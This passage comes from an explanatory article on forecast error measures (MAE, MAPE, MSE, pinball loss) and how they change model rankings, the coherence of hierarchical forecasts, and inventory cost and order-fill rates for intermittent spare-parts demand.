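These handicaps can change which model wins if they are larger than the gap between the models. In the M4 data above, the ten leading methods were within 4% of each other on the MASE. If sales are steady, with σ near 0.1, the handicap is too small to change the winner except in a near tie. With σ at 0.5, it can change the winner in a close comparison under the MAE and in nearly any comparison under the MAPE.

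Zeros in the data make the handicap even larger. For the spare part that sells 10 units on one day in ten, forecasting the true mean gives an MAE 80% higher than forecasting zero. For the asset price in Gneiting's simulation, the handicap under the MAE is 13%.

The handicap affects a ranking only if the models aim at different targets. If they all forecast means, MAE puts them all at a similar disadvantage and often leaves their order unchanged. This may explain why Fildes and Makridakis saw no effect from a mismatch between training loss and measure in the competitions of the 1980s. Assuming a shared target is less safe today, since some models train on squared error and others on absolute error or quantiles, a mismatch that Hewamalage and colleagues found in published comparisons.

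Switching TimesFM-3's forecast from the median to the mean of its deciles changed its average MASE by no more than 0.01 on seven of the nine types of simulated series. But MASE rose from 0.835 to 0.875 on series with a sudden jump in level, and by about a third on intermittent series. So people who found that matching the forecast to the measure hardly matters and those who found that it matters a lot were probably both right about their own data.

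### Choosing a target

Gneiting recommends announcing the measure, or the quantity wanted, before anyone makes a forecast. This takes no extra work and makes the comparison fair, but someone has to know what the forecast is for.

A forecaster can also issue a different forecast for each measure, as Mr. Bayes does, but this causes problems when forecasts have to add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two products whose sales both follow a skewed gamma distribution with density y × exp(−y) and mean 2. The best forecast under the MAPE is the median after reweighting this density by 1/y. That gives exp(−y), whose median is ln 2, or 0.693.

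| Measure | Best forecast for each product | Sum of the two | Best forecast for total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

The last column assumes that the two products sell independently. The best MAPE forecast for the total is then almost twice the sum of the best MAPE forecasts for the products. If the products tend to sell well on the same days, with a correlation of 0.78, the best MAPE forecast for the total falls to 1.667 and the best MAE forecast to 3.420. Only under squared error do the best forecasts for the products always add up to the best forecast for the total. A company that wants its store forecasts to sum to its warehouse forecast therefore has good reason to use squared error, or a scaled version such as the RMSSE.

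The remaining option is to forecast the whole distribution and score that. A common score is the pinball loss. For a quantile forecast q at level τ, such as 0.9 for the 90th percentile, the loss is:

τ × (y − q) if the actual value y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.5 this is half the absolute error. Averaging it over the nine deciles gives one score that does not depend on which single number the forecaster reports.

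On the intermittent series, scaled pinball loss cleared up much of the confusion about TimesFM-3. The model's average loss was 0.288 to 0.325, about 15% below that of the general-purpose classical methods. But those methods assumed normally distributed errors, which put some probability on negative sales. Using the deciles of each series' own history as the forecast scored 0.282 to 0.314, slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length, so the model had learned roughly the distribution of past sales.

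On the rain gauges, a similar score for distributions barely changed with the size of the model, and for the typical stretch it equalled the score of an all-zero forecast. Scoring distributions can also give a very different ranking from a point measure. When Islam and Mohammed scored prediction intervals instead of point forecasts, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.02 for customers with intermittent demand. A team that uses only one number per product may learn little from the interval ranking.

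### Accuracy and the cost of stock

A demand forecast matters to a shop because it determines how much the shop stocks. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs $3 and each unsold unit costs $1. Stocking one more unit saves $3 if demand is higher than the current stock and wastes $1 if it is not. The shop should therefore add units until the probability of covering demand reaches 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. This stock level, the 75th percentile of demand, also minimizes the expected pinball loss at τ = 0.75, because the cost in dollars is exactly four times that loss.

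In this example, a shop's daily demand is the roll of a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12, and the shop stocks exactly what it forecasts.

| Measure | Optimal forecast | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 2 | $8.17 |
| MAE | 3 to 4 | $6.50 to $5.50 |
| MSE | 4.5 | $5.33 |
| Pinball loss at 75% | 5 | $5.17 |

No general-purpose measure has the cheapest stock level as its optimal forecast. The mean is close to that level here only because of these particular costs. If an unsold unit cost more than a lost sale, the mean would be too much to stock.

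For goods that remain in stock from one day to the next, the timing of an error matters as well as its size. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) compares two models over 14 periods. Model A forecasts a demand for 8 units one period too early. Model B forecasts only 4 units, also one period early, and is otherwise as accurate as Model A.

Model A's absolute errors are 8 units in the early period and 8 in the next, a total of 16, while Model B's are 4 and 8, a total of 12. Model B therefore has the lower MAE (0.86 against 1.14), RMSE and MASE. But if the forecasts are deliveries to a warehouse, Model A's deliveries mean storing 8 units for one period, while Model B's leave customers 4 units short for the rest of the test.

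Martin and colleagues propose a measure that adds up these costs. With a weight of 0.75 on each unit short per period and 0.25 on each unit in storage, Model A costs 0.14 and Model B costs 2.00. On their figures, Model B would be cheaper only if storing a unit for one period cost more than nine times as much as being one unit short. The MAE and RMSE give Model A the same double penalty as a weather forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place.

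The largest test of the link between accuracy and service is *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026), which compared 38 forecasting methods for spare parts at a logistics company. The company earns credit for an order only if every part in it is available. If an order contains five parts and each is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company can fill only 59% of such orders completely.

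Each method's forecasts went into the same stocking rule, which set a target level from the expected demand over seven months plus a safety margin. The test then replayed 20,330 real orders. Accuracy was measured with a version of the MASE for total demand over six months, using the average of the last three months as the baseline.

More accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between the accuracy ranking and the service ranking was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. A weighted moving average was the most accurate method, while Croston's method and ADIDA, both designed for intermittent demand, ranked 35th and 37th. The accurate methods tended to forecast about the right amount or slightly too little. The specialised methods kept forecasting demand in periods when there was none, which lowered their accuracy but left more parts in stock.

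To correct Chronos-2's bias, Chin and colleagues then changed how the model rescales each series, without retraining it. The share of orders the company could fill completely rose from 54% to 63%.

A ranking by service is biased toward high forecasts, because it counts shortages but not the cost of the extra stock. Doubling every forecast would fill more orders and improve a method's rank. The negative correlation therefore does not show that the less accurate methods were better value. A fair test would compare methods at the same stock cost, or add the cost of shortages to the cost of stock. The result also depends on the type of demand. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on the much smoother M5 retail data, in which accuracy and inventory performance had a weak positive relationship.
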